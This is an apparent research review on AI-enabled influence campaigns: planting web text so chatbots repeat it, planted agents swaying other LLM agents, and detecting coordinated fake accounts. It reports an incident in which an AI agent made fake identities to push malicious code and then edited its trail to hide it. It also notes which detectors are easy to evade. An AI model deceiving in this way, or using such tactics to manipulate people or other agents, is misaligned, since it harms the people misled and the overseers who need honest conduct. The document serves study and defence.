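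Laundering works best on subjects that few reliable pages cover, because a search then returns whatever exists. Researchers call such a gap a data void. An analysis in Lawfare describes how a story that has spread through fringe outlets can fill the void and then be repeated by AI systems that summarise the web. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports such a case from the US midterm campaign. A fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

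Some operators appear to write for machines from the start. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in little over a week. A search engine can index all of them, though hardly anyone would read that many.

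### Has the Pravda network corrupted chatbots?

The best-known case of writing for machines is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. In 2024 it comprised about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network therefore carries out the middle of the laundering process, making a few sources look like many.

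The suspected aim is "LLM grooming", which means planting text online so that language models repeat it. A developer might collect the articles as training data, in which case the model could absorb the claims permanently. Or a chatbot might find the articles when it searches the web to answer a question. The second route is faster, but the developer can block it more easily by changing what the search returns.

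In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article published by Al Jazeera that July, criticizes the method. NewsGuard would not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. Two thirds of the prompts either pushed the chatbot towards a falsehood or assumed it was true. NewsGuard also counted answers as disinformation when they warned the user that the claim was unverified.

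Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked disinformation site. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites when there is little else to cite (a data void), and that this can be explained without deliberate manipulation of the models. An informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) supports this. It tried two of NewsGuard's stories on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers, whose articles had filled the void.

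The newest measurement, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated a contested or false claim.

| Test | Questions | Models | Answers that repeated the claim |
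|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, many prompts leading | 10 chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked stories | 4 chatbots | 5% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models | 70% and 71% |

The three teams asked different models different questions and counted different things, so these figures do not show that chatbots improved in 2025 and then collapsed. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to doubt it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. None of the tests estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter a planted claim, because few people ask about subjects chosen for their lack of coverage.

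One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral once answered just "yes". Over eight repetitions of the question, some of its answers said there was no evidence, some attributed the claim to the Russian Defence Ministry, and some stated the capture as fact. Claude repeated the claim but warned that every report it could find came from Russian state media quoting the ministry. It could give that warning only because the reports still named their source. If someone had first republished the story without naming the ministry, Claude would have found the same agreement but no sign that the reports shared a source.

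GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 comparable searches without the list and in only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the claims may have already reached sites not on the list, which is the purpose of laundering.

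There is much less evidence for the training route. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the Pravda sites look purpose-built for web crawlers because they duplicate articles across many domains, are awkward to use and attract few visitors. The Decoder cites traffic data that gives one of them fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. These are reasonable signs of intent, although a site that tried and failed to attract human readers would look much the same. They do not show that any model learned the claims in training. Developers routinely remove duplicate text from training data, which should reduce the influence of a network that mostly republishes. The Volnoye answers came from web searches about recent events, so they support only the search route.

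An agent on a forum may look up a claim before posting and treat the search results as an independent check on what other accounts have said, even though the same operator could have supplied both the posts and the search results.

### Do the campaigns change anyone's mind?

Most of the evidence on human audiences is less alarming than the production figures. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, though some operations failed because the company shut them down before they could gather an audience, not because the method was weak. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains an open question whether they move public opinion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that AI systems can persuade people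 in conversation, but that turning that ability into real-world influence may be harder.

A campaign can also succeed without persuading anyone. Researchers at Clemson University tracked false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) describe the study as measuring what people talk about rather than what they believe. Someone who searches for a rumour may well be trying to debunk it, but the search still leads them to a subject on which the campaign may have written most of the available pages.

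University of Zurich researchers ran the closest thing to a field test of persuasion by AI personas, without telling the people they were testing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta", which is an unusually direct measure of persuasion.

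The researchers replied to more than 1,000 posts under accounts that passed as ordinary users, and compared three ways of writing the replies. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also saw the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their Reddit history. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft paper on the experiment, reported success rates of about 17% for generic replies, 18% for personalised ones and 9% for those from the trained model, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

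The researchers took the human figure from ordinary commenters' records rather than randomly assigning people to the same posts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People on r/changemyview have also asked for counterarguments, which makes them more receptive than most audiences. And the experiment tested how well a single persona argues, not whether ten personas who agree with each other would do better, which is what matters for manufactured consensus.

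The experiment was clearly unethical. Its personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The community's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, but none had. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results, so the best available field data on AI personas never went through peer review.

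### The fake accounts that nobody planned

All of these operators, including the researchers in Zurich, had chosen to deceive. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent had decided on its own to deceive. AISI was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in which each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents had real internet access so they could download tools.

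AISI's *Incident Report* describes a small Sybil attack run by an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, researched its maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

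Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI explains the deception as a by-product of trying to finish the task. The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes went beyond the exercise even with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Most of those actions did not involve fake accounts, so the figure does not measure how often a model would invent supporters.

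In October, AISI (2026) followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model behaved this way. One possibility is that it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in a simulated setting and found that the model often reasoned this way, but gave invalid grounds for it. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

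An agent's owner can therefore become responsible for fake accounts without wanting them or knowing about them. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Someone who runs an agent at home to promote a product or win an argument is unlikely to have such monitoring.

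## Do a few planted agents change what other agents believe?

Psychologists distinguish public compliance, where people repeat the group's view but keep their own, from private acceptance, where their own view changes too. An agent that only complies with a manufactured consensus on a forum will still give its owner the right answer, but an agent that has accepted the false claim may repeat it in its reports and in posts elsewhere.

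Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the classic demonstration of people yielding to a group. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a roomful of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). Compliance (going along with the group) is easier to separate from acceptance (believing the group is right) in a language model than in a person, because an experimenter can ask an agent the question in a separate call that no other participant sees. In such experiments on agents, an agent's "belief" is that private answer.

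### Ten agents discuss one fact

The most direct test is the group chat in *Believed but Not Said*. Ten agents running on the same model discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. Each speaks once per round, in an order that changes every round, and sees the previous five rounds. The attacker controls none, one or three of the ten, and these planted agents all argue for the same wrong answer. For example, they say that Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, when the author is John Wyndham. Their instructions are to sound confident, push back politely against doubt and invent no sources, so they offer little evidence for their answer.

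Before the discussion and after every round, the experimenters ask each benign agent for its private answer. A separate model labels these answers and classifies each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim. The 143 questions come from three standard sets, and the experimenters kept only those for which a screening model, answering alone, almost never gave the chosen wrong answer.

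| Planted agents | Benign agents that end on the false answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0 to 3% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 19 to 74% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 27 to 81% |

The change is also fast. In five of the six models tested, half of the agents that eventually switched had done so after one round, and about 80% of the final effect had appeared by round four.

### One persistent voice does most of the damage

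One planted agent has about three quarters as much effect as three. A forum that caught two of the three before the discussion began would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the damage. In this setting, the operator's influence does not depend mainly on the number of identities.

Part of the explanation is that benign agents do much of the persuading. With three planted agents present, a benign agent that had not yet switched had a 9% chance of switching in a given round if no other benign agent had switched, and a 66% chance if five or more had. Some of that rise may come from differences between questions, since a question that fools agents easily will produce both more converts and faster switching. But each convert can act as an extra planted agent that the operator did not have to create. On a real forum, a search for accounts with a common owner would not flag a convert,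 because it belongs to someone else.

The presence of other benign agents gave surprisingly little protection. The experimenters also paired one planted agent with one benign agent, so that the planted agent wrote half of all messages instead of a tenth. Benign agents ended on the false answer in 45.6% of cases in these pairs, compared with 39.3% in the group of ten. The rate was therefore about a seventh lower with eight more benign agents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between models. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 83.3% in the pair to 45.9% in the group, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 46.7% to 70.7%.

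Three planted agents write three times as many messages as one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Sybil attacker would persuade better with three accounts than with one that posts three times as often. The result also concerns only persuasion in a discussion. In a forum that ranks posts by votes, each extra account still adds a vote.

Other experiments suggest that a lone saboteur succeeds only when the falsehood is plausible. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of agents ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a shipwreck or a crash on the Moon. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, yet performance hardly fell. The paper's explanation is that the teams sought compromise, which diluted every member's ranking, including the bad one. A group can't compromise in this way between Wyndham and Spark. The worst possible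 ranking is also easy to recognise as bad.

A group is easier to mislead when its members depend on one another for information. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents tried to recover the facts of a story from testimony. A majority reached the truth in 72.5% of runs without a deceiver and in 14.2% of runs with one.

Agents can mislead each other without lying. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of a group a misleading passage to read and told none of them to deceive. When one agent in three had read it, debate did no better than a majority vote among agents that hadn't talked to each other. Debate helped only when the misinformed agents were the majority, and then it beat voting by up to 24 percentage points. Agents can therefore correct each other, but in these tests they did so mainly where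 a vote would have failed.

### Most of the change never appears in the discussion

With three planted agents, benign agents that had heard the claim privately believed the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. The title *Believed but Not Said* refers to this gap.

One discussion was about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but the planted agents said Orchies. A benign agent called Grace privately answered "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In the chat during that round, Grace only remarked on how many participants had come across Amsterdam and asked what might explain the discrepancy, so anyone reading the chat would have thought Grace was undecided.

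When agents privately held the false answer, they endorsed it in 34.3% of their messages, ignored it in 36.6%, hedged in 21.2% and rejected it in 7.4%. Agents that still had the right answer rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. A lack of endorsements or objections in a thread is therefore poor evidence of what the agents believe.

The private answers could have been summaries of the chat, because the question told agents to use both their own knowledge and what the group had discussed. To check, the experimenters went back to the saved discussions and asked a sample of the agents what they themselves believed. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%, and 9.1% of the agents that had given the false answer returned to the correct one. The discussion does not alter the underlying model, so an agent that no longer had the chat in its context would presumably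 return to its original answer, unless it had saved the claim in its notes.

The labels are a weaker part of the evidence because a model assigned them all. A second model relabelled 200 private answers and agreed with 87.5% of the labels. Correcting for the differences would lower the 60.5% to 57.8%. Public messages are harder to label, and the experimenters acknowledge that they may have missed some implicit endorsements. The gap between private answers and public messages may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looks.

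The setting also favoured the attacker. The agents could not look anything up, many of the questions were obscure, and none of the six models was among the strongest available in October 2026. An agent that is unsure who wrote a novel has some reason to listen to a confident stranger, but it is wrong to count the same stranger's repetitions as further evidence. Ignorance is only part of the explanation, because planted agents also changed answers that had been correct. On one question set, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of the questions correctly beforehand. With three planted agents present, HY3 gave up 25% of its correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

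Real forums also mix models, whereas all the agents in a given chat ran on the same one. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) notes that this simplification is common in research on groups of agents. Using a single model may exaggerate the danger. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), adding one honest agent from a different model family reduced the damage from an adversary in every setting tested.

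### When agents agree in public only

Other researchers have found the reverse, with agents giving way in public but keeping their own view in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents spend five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that the other would see and one that it was told was confidential. In some runs, one agent had a reason to please the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant application that depended on the other's goodwill.

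The agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of turns without that added pressure and in 39.9% with it. In one confidential answer, an agent explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" partly out of regard for its sponsor's influence, although it still thought the evidence for promotion was insufficient. Under pressure, the two positions differed in over 90% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% to 67% for GPT-5.4, and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

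Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether models conform more when others can see their votes. They told a model that it preferred to display an apple in a room, that the other people it had asked preferred a banana, and that it now had to vote. Two versions of the prompt differed only in a sentence saying either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each vote. Four of six models switched to the others' choice more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote alone, but it switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review.

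BenchForm, which researchers often cite alongside these studies, cannot separate compliance from acceptance because it has no private channel. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced the benchmark, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question after six other participants have given their answers. When all six were wrong, five leading models of the time got wrong an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues also asked two models, in a sample of cases where they had conformed, what they would choose if they could answer again. Llama 3 70B would have changed its answer in 151 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 32 of 260.

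A consensus can last because people go along with it, even if none of them believes it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) illustrates it with a 1993 study of American college students. Many were privately uncomfortable with the drinking on campus but assumed their peers were comfortable with it, so the custom persisted.

The two patterns probably reflect two kinds of influence that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. Normative influence comes from wanting to be accepted or to avoid conflict, and it mainly affects what people say in front of others. Informational influence comes from treating others' answers as evidence, and it can change a private view. The agents that owed something to a sponsor had a reason to agree aloud but had learned nothing new about the candidate. The agents in the chat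 about *The Kraken Wakes* had no reason to please anyone, but they had heard a confident answer to a question they could not look up. Bito and colleagues found signs of both influences in the same models. Five of the six models were also more likely to follow the others when told that the others had inspected the room.

An operator can have planted agents confidently assert a false claim, which may spread to more agents than the thread shows. The operator can also use threats to an agent's reputation, which may silence objections without changing many private answers. Anyone who judges the damage from public posts alone will tend to underestimate it in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

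### Is a changed answer always conformity?

Language models often change their answers even without seeing anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents a large set of exam questions and selected those on which the five disagreed. They then asked each agent to reconsider without showing it any other answer, and 37% of the answers changed. When agents could see what the others had chosen, they switched to a peer's answer in 29.3% of the cases where they had kept their own answer after reconsidering alone.

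Of those 960 adopted answers, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a different question set, 8.8% of answers changed when the researchers simply asked again, and 16.7% when they asked the model to reconsider.

This weakens the BenchForm figures, because Weng and colleagues count a model as conforming whenever it is right alone and wrong in the group, even if its new answer is not the group's. Some of the 23.5% may therefore be ordinary instability in the models' answers. The problem affects *Believed but Not Said* much less, because its groups without planted agents also talked for 16 rounds, and almost none of their members switched to the false answer that planted agents promoted in the other groups.

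In another setting, Hao and colleagues showed agents four peer answers, varied how many were correct, and found that this number mattered a great deal.

| Correct answers among the four peers | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

An operator who changed one of two correct answers to a wrong one would cut accuracy from 61.2% to 14.0%. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), accuracy fell as more participants gave the same wrong answer, but extra participants had little effect when their answers differed from one another.

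These results are compatible with the finding that one planted agent causes most of the damage. An agent that sees a single list of answers can judge them by little except how many accounts gave each one, so an operator needs enough accounts to dominate the list. In a long discussion, one account has time to persuade other agents and build a majority.

### Which voices do agents follow?

Agents also give an account more or less weight depending on its label. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven other participants, all of which were wrong. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the participants had no label, 16.7% when they were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another group.

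Even arbitrary group labels affected how often models were persuaded. When the researchers assigned a model to Group Blue, a wrong majority from Group Green persuaded it in only 4.2% of trials. Models followed participants labelled as AI assistants in 17.4% of trials and those labelled as human in 11.8%, though the human rate was not reliably different from the rate for unlabelled participants. Describing participants as safety-aligned raised the rate to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. A fake account can usually claim whichever label is most likely to persuade its audience.

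An honest dissenter may not help models much. In Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from 32% to about 5.5%. But Soffer and colleagues found that when the wrong majority came from a model's own group, a correct ally from that group made no clear difference, and one from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step helped more, halving the basic conformity rate to 6.7% and removing most of the group effects.

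Operators can also manufacture a reputation by having fake accounts praise each other, which creates a record of agreement. Bito and colleagues gave six models an invented record of this kind, in which other participants at earlier meetings kept agreeing with one speaker. Four of the models became more likely to follow that speaker on an unrelated question.

A history of accuracy can have a similar effect. In one version of BenchForm, the other participants answer several questions correctly before they all give a wrong answer. On questions each model could answer alone, this raised GPT-4o's error rate from 24.4% to 37.9% and Llama 3 70B's from 14.7% to 44.4%, but lowered Gemma 2 27B's from 39.7% to 28.4%. An account that behaves well for months before it deceives may therefore gain much influence over some models and none over others.

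### Do the strongest models resist?

Frontier models of late 2026 still follow a group, but only towards answers that are already plausible to them. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers had each model fill the gap in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word without a group's influence. In a sentence about the "___ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless".

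The researchers then had the models choose between that favourite word and an alternative, first without showing them anyone else's choice and then with a list of participants who had all chosen the alternative. The table gives the average increase in how often the models chose the alternative.

| The alternative that ten participants chose | Increase |
|---|---|
| A word the model often wrote unprompted | 49 percentage points |
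| A word it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| A word it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 |

For words the model already used, a single participant produced an increase of 22 points, nearly half the increase produced by ten. Adding participants beyond five had almost no further effect. With ten participants, the increase for these words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

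Choosing a near-synonym of "relentless" is not really a false belief, so these percentages do not predict how often the same models would accept a false fact. But the pattern fits the other experiments. Agents accepted Muriel Spark, a plausible answer because she was a novelist, while the teams in the survival exercise disregarded the worst possible ranking. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that an attacker could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

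More capable models are not necessarily harder to deceive. Of the three models in *When Truth Is Distributed*, Grok-4.5 recovered the truth most often without a deceiver but least often with one, a drop of 79 percentage points. Stronger models may also be less relevant to forums than they seem, since an owner who runs an agent around the clock has good reason to choose a cheap model.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

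Forums agree on some things that have no right answer, such as what to call a new technique or which format to use for sharing notes. Researchers use the naming game to study how such conventions form. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) describes the original version, in which agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name for an object. The speaker picks a word from its list. If the hearer knows the word, both delete every other word. Otherwise the hearer adds it to its own list. The population ends up with one word even though no agent sees the whole population.

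Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli adapted the game for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). Two agents meet and choose a name at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent remembers only its own last few meetings and is not told that it belongs to a larger group. With every model tested, populations of 24 agents choosing from ten names converged on a single name.

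The paper lists how often Llama 3.1 70B chose each of two names, Q and M, after every likely history. For example, four agents with no history, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, would choose almost at random.

| Round | Meeting | Choices | Result | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Ben | Q, M | −50 each | Both switch: Ann to M (95%), Ben to Q (99.5%) |
| 1 | Cara and Dan | M, M | +100 each | Both stay with M (99%) |
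| 2 | Ann and Cara | M, M | +100 each | Both stay with M (over 99%) |
| 2 | Ben and Dan | Q, M | −50 each | Ben switches to M (85%), Dan to Q (84%) |
| 3 | Ann and Ben | M, M | +100 each | |
| 3 | Cara and Dan | M, Q | −50 each | |

After three rounds, three of the four agents are choosing M. Agents repeat a name after it succeeds and switch after it fails, so whichever name gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

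Llama 3.1 70B also favours M in a way that no test of a single agent would reveal. An agent with no history is neutral, but one that has tried both names and failed each time is not. If it tried M and then Q, it returns to M 85% of the time, whereas if it tried Q and then M, it returns to Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, this asymmetry makes M the usual winner.

Suppose everyone has settled on Q and an operator adds a committed agent, which always chooses M. Ann, who remembers one success with Q, meets the committed agent and fails. She is then 94% likely to try M. If she does, she causes a failure with Ben, who was still using Q. Ben is now 94% likely to choose M next, and Ann 55%. One agent choosing M has become about one and a half on average, so M can spread without further help. If everyone had settled on M and the committed agent chose Q, the same calculation would give 15%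 and 84%, or almost exactly one agent. Q would then persist without spreading, and the operator would have to keep adding pressure.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that agents remember only two meetings, while most of the experiments allowed five. But it agrees with Ashery and colleagues' observation that populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

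In other models, a convention held until the committed agents reached a critical mass, and then the whole population switched. The share required ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67% (16 in 24) for Llama 2 70B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in between. Agents in the Llama 3 70B test remembered only three meetings, which probably made them easier to sway, so the set-up may explain part of the gap.

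Earlier research suggested a narrower range. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) gives a threshold of 10% for the theoretical naming game, 25% in experiments with people, and 30% to 40% in studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership. The theoretical figure falls to about 7% if only the hearer updates its list, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). The 25% figure comes from an online game with 194 people in ten groups, described in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024).

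None of these thresholds would protect an open forum for long. With 9,000 honest agents, an operator needs 1,000 fake accounts to make up 10% of the population, 3,000 to make up 25%, and 18,000 to make up 67%. At the earlier estimate of 18 cents per persona, the text for 18,000 accounts would cost $3,240 a month. Agents on a forum also do not meet in random pairs, so an operator could concentrate on one small community and reach the threshold there with far fewer accounts.

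### Why a fact is different

In the naming game, M is the right choice if most other agents choose it. Each agent that switches to M makes it a better choice for the rest, so committed agents change the right answer rather than deceive others about it. An honest agent that switches is responding sensibly to the meetings it has had, and it could not have learned through research that Q was better.

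John Wyndham wrote *The Kraken Wakes* no matter how many agents say otherwise, and one agent with access to a library catalogue could show that nine others were wrong. The agents in *Believed but Not Said* had only their own memories and each other to consult, so a false claim spread among them much as a convention does, with each agent that accepted it making the next more likely to do so. A search engine lets agents check a claim against something outside the group, but only if the operator has not also supplied the search results.

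Many forum discussions mix questions of fact with questions of convention. Somebody can inspect a piece of software's code to find out whether it steals passwords, but whether it is the tool that everyone uses is partly a convention. If a few hundred fake accounts say that everyone uses it, they may persuade enough real agents to install it that the claim comes true.

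## Which traces still reveal that many accounts have one operator?

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) studied sockpuppets in nine comment communities, including those of CNN, Breitbart and NPR, with 2.9 million users in all. Nobody had labelled the fake accounts, so the researchers looked for shared IP addresses. They first discarded the most heavily used addresses, because a whole company can share one. They then assumed that two accounts had one owner if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. This gave 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

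The two accounts in a pair wrote more like each other than like comparable ordinary users. They were also more likely to appear in the same discussion at the same time, and in 30% of cases one backed the other's arguments. A classifier that judged whether two accounts shared an owner reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen pair with a shared owner above a randomly chosen pair without one 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For a single account the AUC was only 0.68, because most of the evidence lay in how the accounts related to each other.

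The score of 0.90 may be partly due to the labels, which already required a pair of accounts to post together. The data also missed operators who used a separate connection for each account, so the score applies to fairly careless operators.

### How to build a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison from pairs to whole groups. An investigator picks a type of action that independent people would rarely have in common, such as posting the same obscure link, and joins any two accounts that share it. Rare actions count for more than popular ones. The investigator then removes the weak ties and treats the accounts still connected as suspects. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a stricter version that counts a shared link only if both accounts posted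 it within a set period.

For example, suppose a forum has 64 accounts and the investigator looks at links that two accounts posted within an hour of each other. Each link gets a weight of log₂(64 / *n*), where *n* is the number of accounts that posted it. A link that half the forum posted has a weight of 1, and a link that only two accounts posted has a weight of 5.

| Pair | Links in common | Accounts that posted each link | Strength of tie |
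|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 3 | 4, 4 and 2 | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 |
| Ash and Cedar | 3 | 32, 32 and 32 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Ash and Dale | 1, but nine days apart | 4 | 0 |

Ash shares three links with Birch and three with Cedar, but its tie to Birch is much stronger because the links they share are rare. If accounts chose links independently, the chance that a random account had posted all three popular links would be about 1 in 2³, or 1 in 8, so several accounts would match Ash by luck. For the three rare links, the chance would be about 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192.

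A match that two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 8,192 chance of producing by luck is strong evidence of a shared operator in a forum with 64 accounts, which has only 2,016 possible pairs. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, and if each pair had that chance, about 6,100 would match by luck. In a larger forum, a match has to be less likely to occur by luck to count as strong evidence.

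Real accounts also differ in how much they post, so the chance of a match is hard to calculate directly. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) estimated it by randomly reassigning actions among accounts 1,000 times, keeping each account's total and each action's popularity the same. They retained only the ties between accounts that were stronger than this shuffling would usually produce.

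Pacheco and colleagues used their method to find six Twitter accounts that had passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts appeared to be raising money for both sides. The researchers stress that coordination doesn't prove automation or malice, and they recommend that a person inspect every suspicious group.

### Which signs survive when a model writes the posts?

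In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested five kinds of detector against campaigns written by a language model. They started with real posts from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added fake channels to their copy of the data, so they knew exactly which ones a detector should find.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. For each one, the model imitated the style of a real channel and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most campaigns, four posts that promoted an invented story.

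| What the detector compares | AUC against a careless campaign | AUC against a more careful one |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 if channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 if each rewords it |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 if all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if they spread posts over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 if posts carry the same link | No better than guessing without one |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for a reworded story with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for a vague story without them |
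| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day, with a vague story |

An operator with a language model can defeat the first three detectors with almost no effort. Similarity of meaning is harder to hide, because the accounts have to tell the same story however they word it. A detector can measure this similarity by turning each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian.

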